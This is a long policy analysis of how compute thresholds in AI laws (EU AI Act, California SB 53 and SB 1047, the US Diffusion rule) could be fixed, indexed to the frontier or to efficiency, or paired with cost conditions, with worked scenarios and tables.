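| Estimate | Gain a year | Years until 10^25 FLOP does what took 10^26 | Years until 10^24 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

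The earlier constant-ability thresholds used a gain of 3, the lowest in the table, and fell from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. At a gain of 6, the threshold would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 over the same period.

The highest rate can't last for long. After three years of 60-fold annual gains, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 4.6 × 10^20, which a single A100 chip at its full rated speed could perform in about two and a half weeks. It is safer to treat such a rate as a measure of how quickly followers catch up with a wasteful leader than to build it into a formula meant to last for years.

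*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models below it, but that this will eventually stop working because small, unmonitored clusters will be enough to train such models. The paper cites a range of 3- to 60-fold for efficiency gains. At 6-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^23 in a little under four years. That much computing costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. A regulator could set a threshold at 10^23 FLOP, but would have trouble finding everyone who crossed it.

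### Whether efficiency gains survive a slowdown

Efficiency may depend on spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from running an old invention at larger scales, and those gains would slow when the scale stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which ability eventually stops improving unless training compute keeps rising.

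The evidence is thin, because the experiments stayed below about 10^18 FLOP and everything above that is extrapolation. Epoch AI also points out that abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a shortage of compute might also lead developers to find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Such methods would make a fixed threshold less effective, because small training runs fall below it.

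So a legislator planning for a slowdown can't safely assume either that efficiency will keep rising 6-fold a year or that it will stall along with spending. Its growth depends largely on how developers get more ability from the compute the law counts, and a spending slump would affect the three main routes differently.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the large model's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives recipes for dividing compute between the two models and shows when ordinary training is the better choice.

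Distillation can give a small model the abilities of a larger one, but it can't by itself produce a model more capable than the best one already trained. After a spending slump, the leading model would hardly improve, so distilled models would catch up with it and then stop. In an overshoot, developers keep building larger models to distill, so the abilities available below the threshold keep rising, though they lag behind those of the larger models.

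A distilled model should also surprise a regulator less. If the large model was above the threshold, its developer had to test it, and the regulator may already know what models distilled from it will be able to do. There is no such warning if the large model's developer is outside the regulator's jurisdiction, or if nobody discloses which model was distilled from which.

When a small model is distilled from a large one, European law does not count the large model's training compute toward the 10^25 presumption of systemic risk. It seems to count that compute toward the lower figure of 10^23, which indicates that a model is general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines this way, so that a small version of a large general-purpose model remains general-purpose. A distilled model can therefore be subject to the same basic duties as the large model without being presumed to pose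 systemic risk. SB 53's definition covers the training and modification of the model itself, so on the most natural reading it also leaves out the large model's training.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers must count this compute in both the EU and California. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment".

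Counting fine-tuning compute toward a threshold makes little difference while the amount remains small. Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of the pre-training compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they report that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models' gain on hard science and mathematics questions was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

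Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1 percent for reinforcement learning. The total is 8.1 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. If the reinforcement learning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some tasks, the model performs those tasks like an ordinary model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. The compute count is accurate, but on those tasks each operation of reinforcement learning improved performance as much as about a thousand operations of pre-training.

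Counting compute used after pre-training becomes more useful as developers scale up reinforcement learning. If the same developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total rises to 1.6 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. Developers have already begun to scale up this stage, and Scher names Grok 4 as a model that used a lot of compute after pre-training. Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore this stage was reasonable for the models of 2024, but following it now would leave out a growing part of what makes a model capable.

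Companies other than the original developer can also do this work. A company that adds reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp could use about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP before reaching a third of the original compute and becoming a provider under EU law. If it used only 1 percent of the original compute, it would need about a thirtieth of that amount. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they have to document only their own changes.

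SB 1047 addressed a wider set of changes. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Most of these take almost no training compute, so a developer can change what a model can do without noticeably increasing the total.

### More computation at the time of use

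A user can also get better answers by letting a finished model run longer, or by having it try a task many times and keeping the best attempt. None of this is training, so it doesn't count toward the laws' compute totals. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies both the AI Act and the 2023 executive order as silent on this use of compute. SB 53's definition likewise covers only training and modification.

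*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more computation at inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, and so break the whole approach. It adds that with many current techniques, performance plateaus as computation increases. In one set of results on abstract puzzles, though, performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

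The cost of running a model might hold some users back. Qwen3-30B-A3B was ten times cheaper to train than its predecessor, but it costs more to use because it writes many more tokens to work out each answer. Scher doubts that running costs offer much protection. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that someone with bad intentions cares whether a model can do the task, not what the attempt costs. A commenter replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can currently do. Both may be right about different harms. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can pay for a thousand attempts, but a harm that depends on mass use becomes expensive to cause.

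Counting inference compute, the computation used to run a model, toward the threshold would be awkward. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a rough measure of ability. With equal weights, a tenfold cut in training compute and a tenfold increase in inference compute would leave the measure unchanged. But the user decides how long a model runs, often long after its release, so the developer has no single number to report before training.

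*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests the simpler option of keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation during use. The lower threshold would probably cover DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall just below it.

### Whether compute is good enough to decide whom to examine

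Critics argue that all this makes compute the wrong thing to measure. Sara Hooker made the technical case in 2024, when she headed Cohere's research arm, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned it into a briefing for policymakers. Cohere trains models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

The first objection in the briefing is that compute does not determine ability. Better data, later training and new designs all matter, and small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Both examples compare a newer small model with an older large one, so they show that methods improve over time, but not that compute is unimportant among models from the same period. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, which adjusts for release period and developer, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent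 to about 69 percent.

The same data partly support both sides, because compute was a good guide to who would build the leading model but a poor one for ranking everyone else. Among the very best models, compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance, and its share rose from 77 percent for the leading model of 2023 to 88 percent for that of early 2025. Across all 809 models, however, it explains only 32 percent of the differences in performance. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for size and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

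Later models have weakened even the first half of that finding. The best performer in the data was GPT-4.5, released just before the new reasoning methods became standard among leading developers. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below the much smaller reasoning model o1-mini at 2.16 and well below GPT-5 at 2.65, though GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Among leading developers, the size of the training run no longer reliably indicates which model is most capable.

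The second complaint is that a model's ability does not determine its risk. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage may supply a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches historical archives and one that summarises patients' notes can be equally capable but carry very different risks. Developers can also train a model to behave more safely without changing its size. Governor Newsom raised a related concern about small, specialised models in risky uses when he vetoed SB 1047. The efficiency studies cannot settle this point because they measure test scores, not harm.

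Heim and Koessler reply that critics such as Hooker misjudge the threshold's purpose. Regulators use it only to decide whom to examine, they argue, so it can be crude as long as it catches most of the models that need attention without giving the regulator too many others to review. The examination determines what the developer must do, and other laws can deal with risks that depend on the setting. Cohere itself concedes that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit", and mainly asks for thresholds that change over time and for additional criteria.

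This reply deals better with over-capture than with under-capture. If a large model is harmless, the tests will show it, and the main loss is the cost of testing. But nobody tests a model that the filter missed. The efficiency estimates and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp suggest that such misses are now the larger problem for a legislator who cares about a fixed level of ability. The Commission can still designate such a model if it learns of one, but in California, New York and Illinois the result of the 10^26 filter is also final.

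## Indexing the threshold to the frontier or to efficiency

A legislator who expects a fixed threshold to become outdated can instead write a formula that adjusts it automatically, either on a timetable or in response to something the regulator measures, such as the size of the largest training run. None of the laws described so far does this. Even the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, defines a frontier model by a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The nearest example is a clause in a January 2025 US export rule that exempted some models by comparing them with the best model anyone could download.

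### Thresholds on a timetable

The simplest formula multiplies a starting threshold T0 by the same factor s every year:

T(t) = T0 × s^t

A fixed threshold is the case where s is 1. With an s of 4, a threshold of 10^26 rises to 4 × 10^26 after one year, 1.6 × 10^27 after two and 6.4 × 10^27 after three. This rule needs no data once the law has passed, and developers can work out the threshold for any future year. Nobody seems to have proposed it for training compute, but the January 2025 export rule did something similar for hardware by setting quarterly limits on the computing power that approved data-centre operators could install in many countries. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the limits corresponded to clusters about 12 months behind the size officials expected the most advanced models to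 need.

The weakness of a timetable is that somebody has to forecast growth when choosing s. The earlier rule of thumb for the number of new models above a threshold shows how errors build up. If M0 is the largest run today, g its yearly growth and b the number of models in each factor-of-ten band, the number of new models a year becomes:

n(t) = b × [log10(M0 / T0) + t × log10(g / s)]

With a b of 15, a largest run of 5 × 10^26 and a threshold of 10^26, the law initially covers about 10 new models a year. If the threshold is then multiplied by 4 each year (s = 4), the number of new models covered annually grows by about 1 each year on trend and by 2.6 in the overshoot, which a regulator could manage. In the slowdown, it shrinks by 7.3 a year and reaches zero after about 17 months, when the threshold passes the largest run. Over three years of slowdown, raising the threshold by a factor of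 up to about 2.2 a year would keep at least the largest run covered. Doubling it each year would leave about 2 new models above the threshold in the third year of a slowdown and 27 on trend.

Lowering the threshold in line with efficiency keeps it at the same level of ability. The formula is the same, with s set to 1/a, where a is the yearly efficiency gain. Heim and Koessler do not recommend making such cuts automatically. The choice of a matters more than anything else in the rule, because the estimates in the previous section are so far apart.

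A regulator could avoid choosing a value for *a* by measuring the efficiency gain directly. It would pick a reference score on a set of tests, find the least compute any developer had used to reach that score each year, and cut the threshold in proportion. But a single unusual model could then distort the result. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok-3 in February 2025 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a threshold tied to that score would have fallen by nine tenths in a week, though training methods had hardly changed. A mistaken compute estimate or an undisclosed case of distillation would have the same effect.

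Another version keeps the threshold fixed and counts effective compute. A model trained in year t with C operations is covered if C × a^t exceeds T0. Each model keeps the efficiency factor from the year it was trained, so weak old models do not become covered later, as they can under a falling threshold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure.

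Both versions bring more companies under regulation over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As hardware, algorithms and shared knowledge reduce that cost, more actors want the capability than a control regime will accept. A regulator that ties the threshold to a constant level of capability would therefore have to cover more developers over time, even if no one trains a larger model.

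### Thresholds tied to the largest models

A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction f of the largest training run to date:

T(t) = f × M(t)

Heim and Koessler mention two versions of a threshold indexed to the frontier, one tied directly to the model with the most training compute and one set at a tenth of that model's compute. Kumar and Manning describe how the second might work. Every three months, the regulator would note the largest existing model. Any model trained in the next three months would be covered if it used at least a tenth of that model's compute.

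Their version judges each model once, when it is new. A law that compared every model with the latest threshold would stop covering older models as the threshold rose. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year from 5 × 10^26 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 falls below a tenth of the largest run after 14 months. Its developer would then have a good argument for dropping its safeguards, although the model would be just as capable as before and might have more users.

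This rule is appealing because it would keep the workload steady. The table gives Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest, along with counts from Epoch AI's database for earlier years.

| Year | Models within a factor of ten | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 (observed) | |
| 2021 | 19 (observed) | |
| 2022 | 16 (observed) | |
| 2023 | 11 (observed) | |
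| 2025 | 14 (median forecast) | 7–25 |
| 2026 | 15 (median forecast) | 6–29 |
| 2027 | 16 (median forecast) | 7–31 |
| 2028 | 15 (median forecast) | 7–35 |

A narrower rule that covers models within a factor of about three of the largest in training compute gives medians of 6 to 8 covered models a year. Widening the factor to about 32 gives medians of 20 to 24.

The flat median offers limited reassurance because it mostly follows from the method. The forecasters assume the same spread of sizes below the largest run every year, so the number of models near the top was almost bound to stay level. The observed counts also show no clear trend, which gives the assumption some support, but they vary by a factor of nearly three over only four years. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to those years, it gave a median of 9 for 2021. The true count was 19, which was within their interval of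 5 to 34. A regulator would need far more staff to oversee 34 models than 5.

The N-largest rule fixes the workload itself. The threshold is the training compute of the Nth largest model of the past twelve months, so the law always covers N models. No bill appears to contain such a rule. Erben and colleagues come close when they recommend that the EU concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but they would have the Commission adjust the number to achieve this. If each factor-of-ten band holds b models, the threshold is:

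T = M / 10^(N/b)

With N at 10 and b at 15, the threshold is the largest run divided by 4.6, or 1.1 × 10^26 today. The rule's weakness is that b appears in the exponent. If a slump leaves only 5 models in each band, the ten largest span two factors of ten, and the regulator examines models trained with as little as a hundredth of the leader's compute. If a boom raises b to 30, the threshold is nearly half the largest run, and dozens of models trained with only slightly less compute fall below it.

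### The open-weight clause in the Diffusion rule

In January 2025, BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, published a rule to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI chips and models. It required a licence to export the parameters of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for US allies. The Commerce Department has since rescinded the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists it as defunct.

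The rule left open-weight models alone because US export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, as the National Law Review notes. That created an obvious oddity. A company might need a licence to export a closed model when anyone abroad could already download one that was just as good. The drafters therefore exempted closed models below a moving level. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), another law firm's analysis, puts that level at the minimum number of operations needed to train a model that performs as well as the most advanced open-weight model. Calling that minimum C_open, the effective threshold was:

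T = the larger of 10^26 and C_open

The threshold could rise above 10^26 but never fall below it. Gibson Dunn describes the exemption differently, as covering closed models that are less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The two descriptions can give opposite results. For example, the best open-weight model available might be DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which matched Grok 4 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. If a company then used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a slightly less powerful closed model, Gibson Dunn's version would exempt it. Perkins Coie's version would still require a licence, because the company used far more operations than the minimum needed to match the open model.

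Under that second version, efficient open-weight developers keep the threshold down. Even if xAI published Grok 4's parameters, C_open would be at most 3.8 × 10^24, because DeepSeek had shown that that amount was enough. The threshold would stay at 10^26 until someone released an open-weight model that nobody could match with less than 10^26.

The rule also had a relative test for closed models built on open ones. Perkins Coie reports that such a model was controlled if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the model's total training operations, whichever was higher. A company starting from an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore add up to 10^26 more, equal to the general threshold, before it needed a licence.

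The open-weight clause makes sense for export control, since keeping a model in the country achieves little if foreigners can get an equally capable one for free. It is a poor fit for safety laws. A closed model with a dangerous ability remains dangerous after someone publishes another with the same ability. There are then two dangerous models, and the clause would remove the duty to test the closed one.

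### Three years of slowdown, trend and overshoot

The table compares all these rules after three years, using the earlier growth rates for the largest run of 1.3-fold a year in the slowdown, 4.6-fold on trend and 6-fold in the overshoot. It starts from a largest run of 5 × 10^26 operations and a fixed threshold of 10^26, so the one-tenth rule starts lower, at 5 × 10^25. The efficiency cut assumes a threefold gain a year. For the open-weight rule, the best open model starts at 3.8 × 10^24 and grows as fast as the largest run, and its compute stands in for C_open. The number in brackets is how many new models exceed the threshold in the third year if each band holds 15.

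| Rule | Slowdown | Trend | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, for comparison | 1.1 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| Fixed number | 1.0 × 10^26 (16) | 1.0 × 10^26 (40) | 1.0 × 10^26 (46) |
| One tenth of the largest run | 1.1 × 10^26 (15) | 4.9 × 10^27 (15) | 1.1 × 10^28 (15) |
| Ten largest models of the year | 2.4 × 10^26 (10) | 1.0 × 10^28 (10) | 2.3 × 10^28 (10) |
| Fourfold increase every year | 6.4 × 10^27 (0) | 6.4 × 10^27 (13) | 6.4 × 10^27 (18) |
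| Cut in line with efficiency | 3.7 × 10^24 (37) | 3.7 × 10^24 (62) | 3.7 × 10^24 (67) |
| Best open-weight model | 1.0 × 10^26 (16) | 3.7 × 10^26 (32) | 8.2 × 10^26 (32) |

The fourfold increase fails worst. It does well on trend, as its drafters would have planned, but after a slowdown the threshold is nearly six times the largest run, so the law covers nothing. A legislator could fix this by capping the timetable's threshold at a tenth of the largest run. The threshold would then be 1.1 × 10^26 after the slowdown, 4.9 × 10^27 on trend and 6.4 × 10^27 after the overshoot.

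After a slowdown, the one-tenth rule puts the threshold almost where the fixed number does, having raised it from 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. The count of 15 models a year may be too low, because it assumes as many models in each band as before, and other developers can catch up when the largest runs stop growing quickly. If spending on chips stays flat, the world's computing power can still grow about 4.5-fold in three years, by the earlier estimate, while the largest run grows only 2.2-fold. If developers keep using the same share of all computing for training, there is room for about twice as many models near the top, and the rule would cover about 30 a year.

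Kumar and Manning's simulation for 2024 illustrates this bunching. They set that year's largest run at the size of GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which was below the 5 × 10^25 of Gemini Ultra the year before, while total compute kept growing. This gave a median of 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, with an interval from 23 to 39, roughly double the median for any later year. These models are simulated, so the result doesn't show that 31 developers actually bunched up in 2024. A deep slump could also lower the count by driving developers out of business. With 5 models in each band, the one-tenth rule would cover only 5 a year.

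In an overshoot, the one-tenth threshold has a different fault. It rises past 10^28 and no longer covers models much more capable than any it covered at the start. With methods 27 times as efficient, a model trained just below it has an effective compute of about 2.9 × 10^29 in today's terms, about 580 times that of today's largest run, yet its developer would have no duties. Even in the slowdown, a model just below the one-tenth threshold has about six times the effective compute of today's largest run, because efficiency keeps improving while the threshold barely changes. The fixed threshold does no better in the slowdown.

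Only lowering the threshold as efficiency improves avoids this, but the threshold then covers many models. The counts of 37, 62 and 67 are probably too low, because the database leaves out many small models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the count for the trend scenario rises to about 75.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run therefore works tolerably in all three futures for a legislator who wants to keep it a constant distance from the frontier. It is a bad rule for a legislator who wants it to track a fixed level of ability, because each record-breaking run raises the threshold and exempts more of the models that have that ability.

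### Who knows the largest run

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run depends on the size of that run, which nobody may know. The largest known run, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is a tenth of what past growth would have produced by September 2026. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would therefore be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the public record is complete, and 5 × 10^26 if a developer has kept up with the trend without disclosing it. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 fall between these figures, so only the lower threshold would cover them.

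Regulators can ask developers how much compute they used, but each regulator gets only some of the figures. Providers notify the European Commission only of models they intend to offer in the EU, and California's transparency reports need not state training compute. According to AGORA's copy, the Diffusion rule would have made approved data-centre operators report their chips twice a year, but chip counts show only what an operator could train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, which is less than European law counts, so a regulator that compared the largest run on a public list with declared totals would be comparing different measures.

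Developers can't look up a competitor's training compute, so the regulator has to publish the threshold. If the threshold is one-tenth of the compute used in the largest run, anyone can multiply it by ten to learn the size of that run, which the company responsible may regard as a trade secret. Rounding the published figure down to the nearest step on a coarse scale, such as 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, would hide most of the detail and keep the threshold from moving every time a new run slightly exceeds the record.

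The law would also have to specify whose training runs count. The largest run in the world might be for a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, or a military model that nobody offers anywhere. Including that run would raise the threshold for companies that may not know it exists. Excluding it would make "the frontier" the largest run visible to a particular regulator, which could differ between the EU and California.

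### Whether one developer can move everyone's threshold

A single model can sharply raise a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, as xAI's Grok-3 would have done in 2025. In January of that year, Perkins Coie described 10^26 as roughly double the compute of the most advanced models, which puts the largest run at about 5 × 10^25. Grok-3, released the next month, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold from about 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. With Kumar and Manning's quarterly periods, a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would have been covered in March 2025 but not in April.

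Grok-3 was also a poor reference point, because an equally capable rival that used a tenth as much compute, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps did, would have landed close to the new threshold and might have escaped it. A wasteful developer can therefore unintentionally exempt efficient competitors. Tying the threshold to the largest run *to date* makes this worse, because that figure never falls. If xAI had then left the business, Grok-3 would still have set the threshold for everyone else.

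A legislator could reduce such jumps by indexing the threshold to the largest run of the second-ranked developer. In Epoch AI's data that run was Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^25, and it would rise only after two companies had scaled up. Capping the threshold's annual rise would also work, but the law would then cover more models after a real jump in training compute.

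Companies seem unlikely to train a huge model just to raise the threshold and avoid paperwork on a smaller one. If the threshold is one-tenth of the largest training run, raising it from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes a run of 10^27 FLOP, which costs about $700 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. A company that wants the large model anyway, however, would also gain the exemption for its smaller model.

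A more realistic worry is that a frontier-relative threshold gives the developer with the largest model a reason to overcount its compute. That model is covered whatever the figure, so a higher total adds no obligations for it and may raise the threshold enough to exempt the developer's smaller models. An overstatement of 30 percent, the margin the Commission allows, would raise everyone's threshold by 30 percent. Auditors would have to check for overcounting as well as for the undercounting that a fixed threshold encourages among developers close to it. They would also have to check the largest model's figure most carefully, whereas under a fixed threshold it would hardly matter whether that model took 5 × 10^26 or 6 × 10^26 operations.

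### What unpredictability costs developers

A developer chooses the size of a run, hires staff and secures its servers before training begins. Some legal duties, such as the EU's duty to notify, can also start early. If the threshold changes after the developer has made its plans, it may have prepared for duties that never apply, or failed to prepare for ones that do.

This uncertainty mainly affects companies about a factor of ten behind the leader in training compute, since any frontier-relative rule covers the leader's largest model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $35 million, so a risk-management programme that turns out to be unnecessary would take a much larger share of the budget than it would for the leader. A rising threshold at least changes in these companies' favour, whereas one that falls with measured efficiency can end up covering a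 model that was safely below it when training started.

The N-largest rule is the hardest to plan for. A developer may not know whether its model ranks tenth or eleventh even after training has finished, because the rank depends on what competitors release in the same year. Setting the threshold at the training compute of the previous year's tenth-largest model would solve this, but the rule might then cover more or fewer than ten models.

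Kumar and Manning's three-month periods give some stability, but a 100-day training run is longer than that, so the threshold could change partway through. It would be safer to apply the threshold in force on the day training begins, and to announce it a year ahead. However, the threshold would then be a tenth of last year's largest run, and would cover more models. With 15 models in each band, a year's delay raises the number of new models covered each year from 15 to about 25 on trend and 27 in the overshoot, but only to 17 in the slowdown. The regulator could offset this by choosing a larger fraction. On trend, 46 percent of last year's largest run is the same as 10 percent of this year's, but if a slowdown follows, that threshold covers only about 7 models.

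Heim and Koessler would let regulators change even a threshold that moves automatically, because regulators may learn more about which models are risky or see a development that the formula left out. That power would have helped after Grok-3, but it also means that developers can't rely on the formula to predict the threshold. A legislator who wants both flexibility and predictability would have to limit how often regulators may change the threshold and specify how much notice they must give.

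## Adding a condition on cost, revenue or research spending

American legislators have often paired the 10^26 threshold with a second condition in dollars, based on the cost of the training run, the developer's revenue or its spending on AI. If the two conditions are joined with "and", the law does not apply when either one is unmet. A fixed dollar amount can also work somewhat like an index, because the amount of computing it buys changes every year without an amendment.

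### SB 1047's $100 million test

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) would have required developers to price the computing at average cloud rates on the day training started. A company that owned its chips, or got them free from a partner, would therefore have counted the same cost as one that rented them. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen with consumer prices.

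If P(t) is the market price of one operation in year t, the effective threshold is:

T(t) = the larger of 10^26 and $100 million / P(t)

Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at the start, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing every year. Then $100 million buys 1.3 × 10^26 operations after one year, 1.7 × 10^26 after two and 2.2 × 10^26 after three. By then a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is twice the compute threshold but still exempt because it costs less than $100 million, so the cost condition now determines which runs are covered. Adjusting the $100 million for inflation of 3 percent a year would raise the three-year figure to about 2.4 × 10^26.

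The rate of 1.3 is close to the one in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, where the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. A newer Epoch AI estimate is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the threshold would reach 3.3 × 10^26 in three years. But the newer estimate is based on bit-operations, not the operations used in the law's threshold, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

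The cost condition replaced a test of expected ability. According to TheZvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft covered any model trained with 10^26 operations *or* expected to match what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. That draft tried to hold ability constant, whereas the amended bill let the threshold rise as computing got cheaper. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought little was lost by the change, because the first hazardous model should be expensive if developers can turn money into ability at all efficiently. That seems right about the first such model, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because followers have matched earlier leaders cheaply.

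The state could not have corrected this by regulation. Inside Global Tech notes that from 2027 an agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, presented the fixed dollar amount as a reassurance to developers. It also conceded that legislators might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous. If the cost of 10^26 operations had fallen to $45 million, for example, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25 without covering any more models.

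### When the price of computing jumps or collapses

Cloud rents do not follow hardware improvements smoothly. An H100 at half its rated 16-bit speed needs about 56 million hours for 10^26 operations, which costs $101 million at $1.80 an hour. (Heim and Koessler's $70 million at the same rent implies only 39 million hours, so the assumed speed matters too.)

GPU rental prices fell until late 2025 and then climbed. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an H100 index that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that one-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and reached $2.35 by March 2026. By October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported transactions at $2.74 and advertised rates at $3.53. Prices rose more for some newer chips.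 Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 160 percent rise for the H200 since January, compared with 35 percent for the H100.

These indexes measure different things, so they can't be combined into one series, but each gives a price to try in the formula. In the table, chips are assumed to run at half their rated speed. Training with 8-bit numbers halves the cost per operation.

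| H100 rent per hour | Effective threshold, 16-bit training | Effective threshold, 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (an invented glut) | 3.6 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| $3.53 (advertised rates, October 2026) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

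If companies build too many data centres and the rent falls from $2.35 to 50 cents, a 16-bit run of 3 × 10^26 operations that used to cost $396 million would cost $84 million. SB 1047 would have covered a model trained before the fall and exempted an identical model trained after it. The first model would have stayed covered because the bill fixed the price at the start of training.

Whether this is a fault depends on the legislator's aim. The cost condition keeps out most of the small companies that a fixed threshold of 10^26 would start to cover in a glut. But if the glut comes after efficiency has tripled each year for three years, a model trained with just under 3.6 × 10^26 operations has an effective compute of nearly 10^28 in today's terms. A legislator worried about what models can do would not want to exempt it.

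In a boom, the cost condition has very little effect. Once compute rental prices are high enough, $100 million buys fewer than 10^26 operations, so only the compute threshold affects which models are covered. The automatic index therefore stops working when training runs are growing fastest.

"Average market price" is also a loose term. An 8-bit run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs $92 million at the October transaction price and $119 million at the advertised one, so whether the law applies depends on which price is used. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists H200 rental rates from $2.09 an hour at one provider to $13.78 at another. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals happen under privately negotiated contracts, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. SB 1047 let developers assess the cost themselves, as long as the assessment was reasonable, and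 a developer near the threshold would have had good reason to prefer an index with lower prices.

The timing of a training run could matter as much. Tunguz (2026) reports that the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A run of 30 million chip-hours would have cost $69 million at the first price and $149 million at the second. A legislator keeping this kind of test could name one price index and average it over a year.

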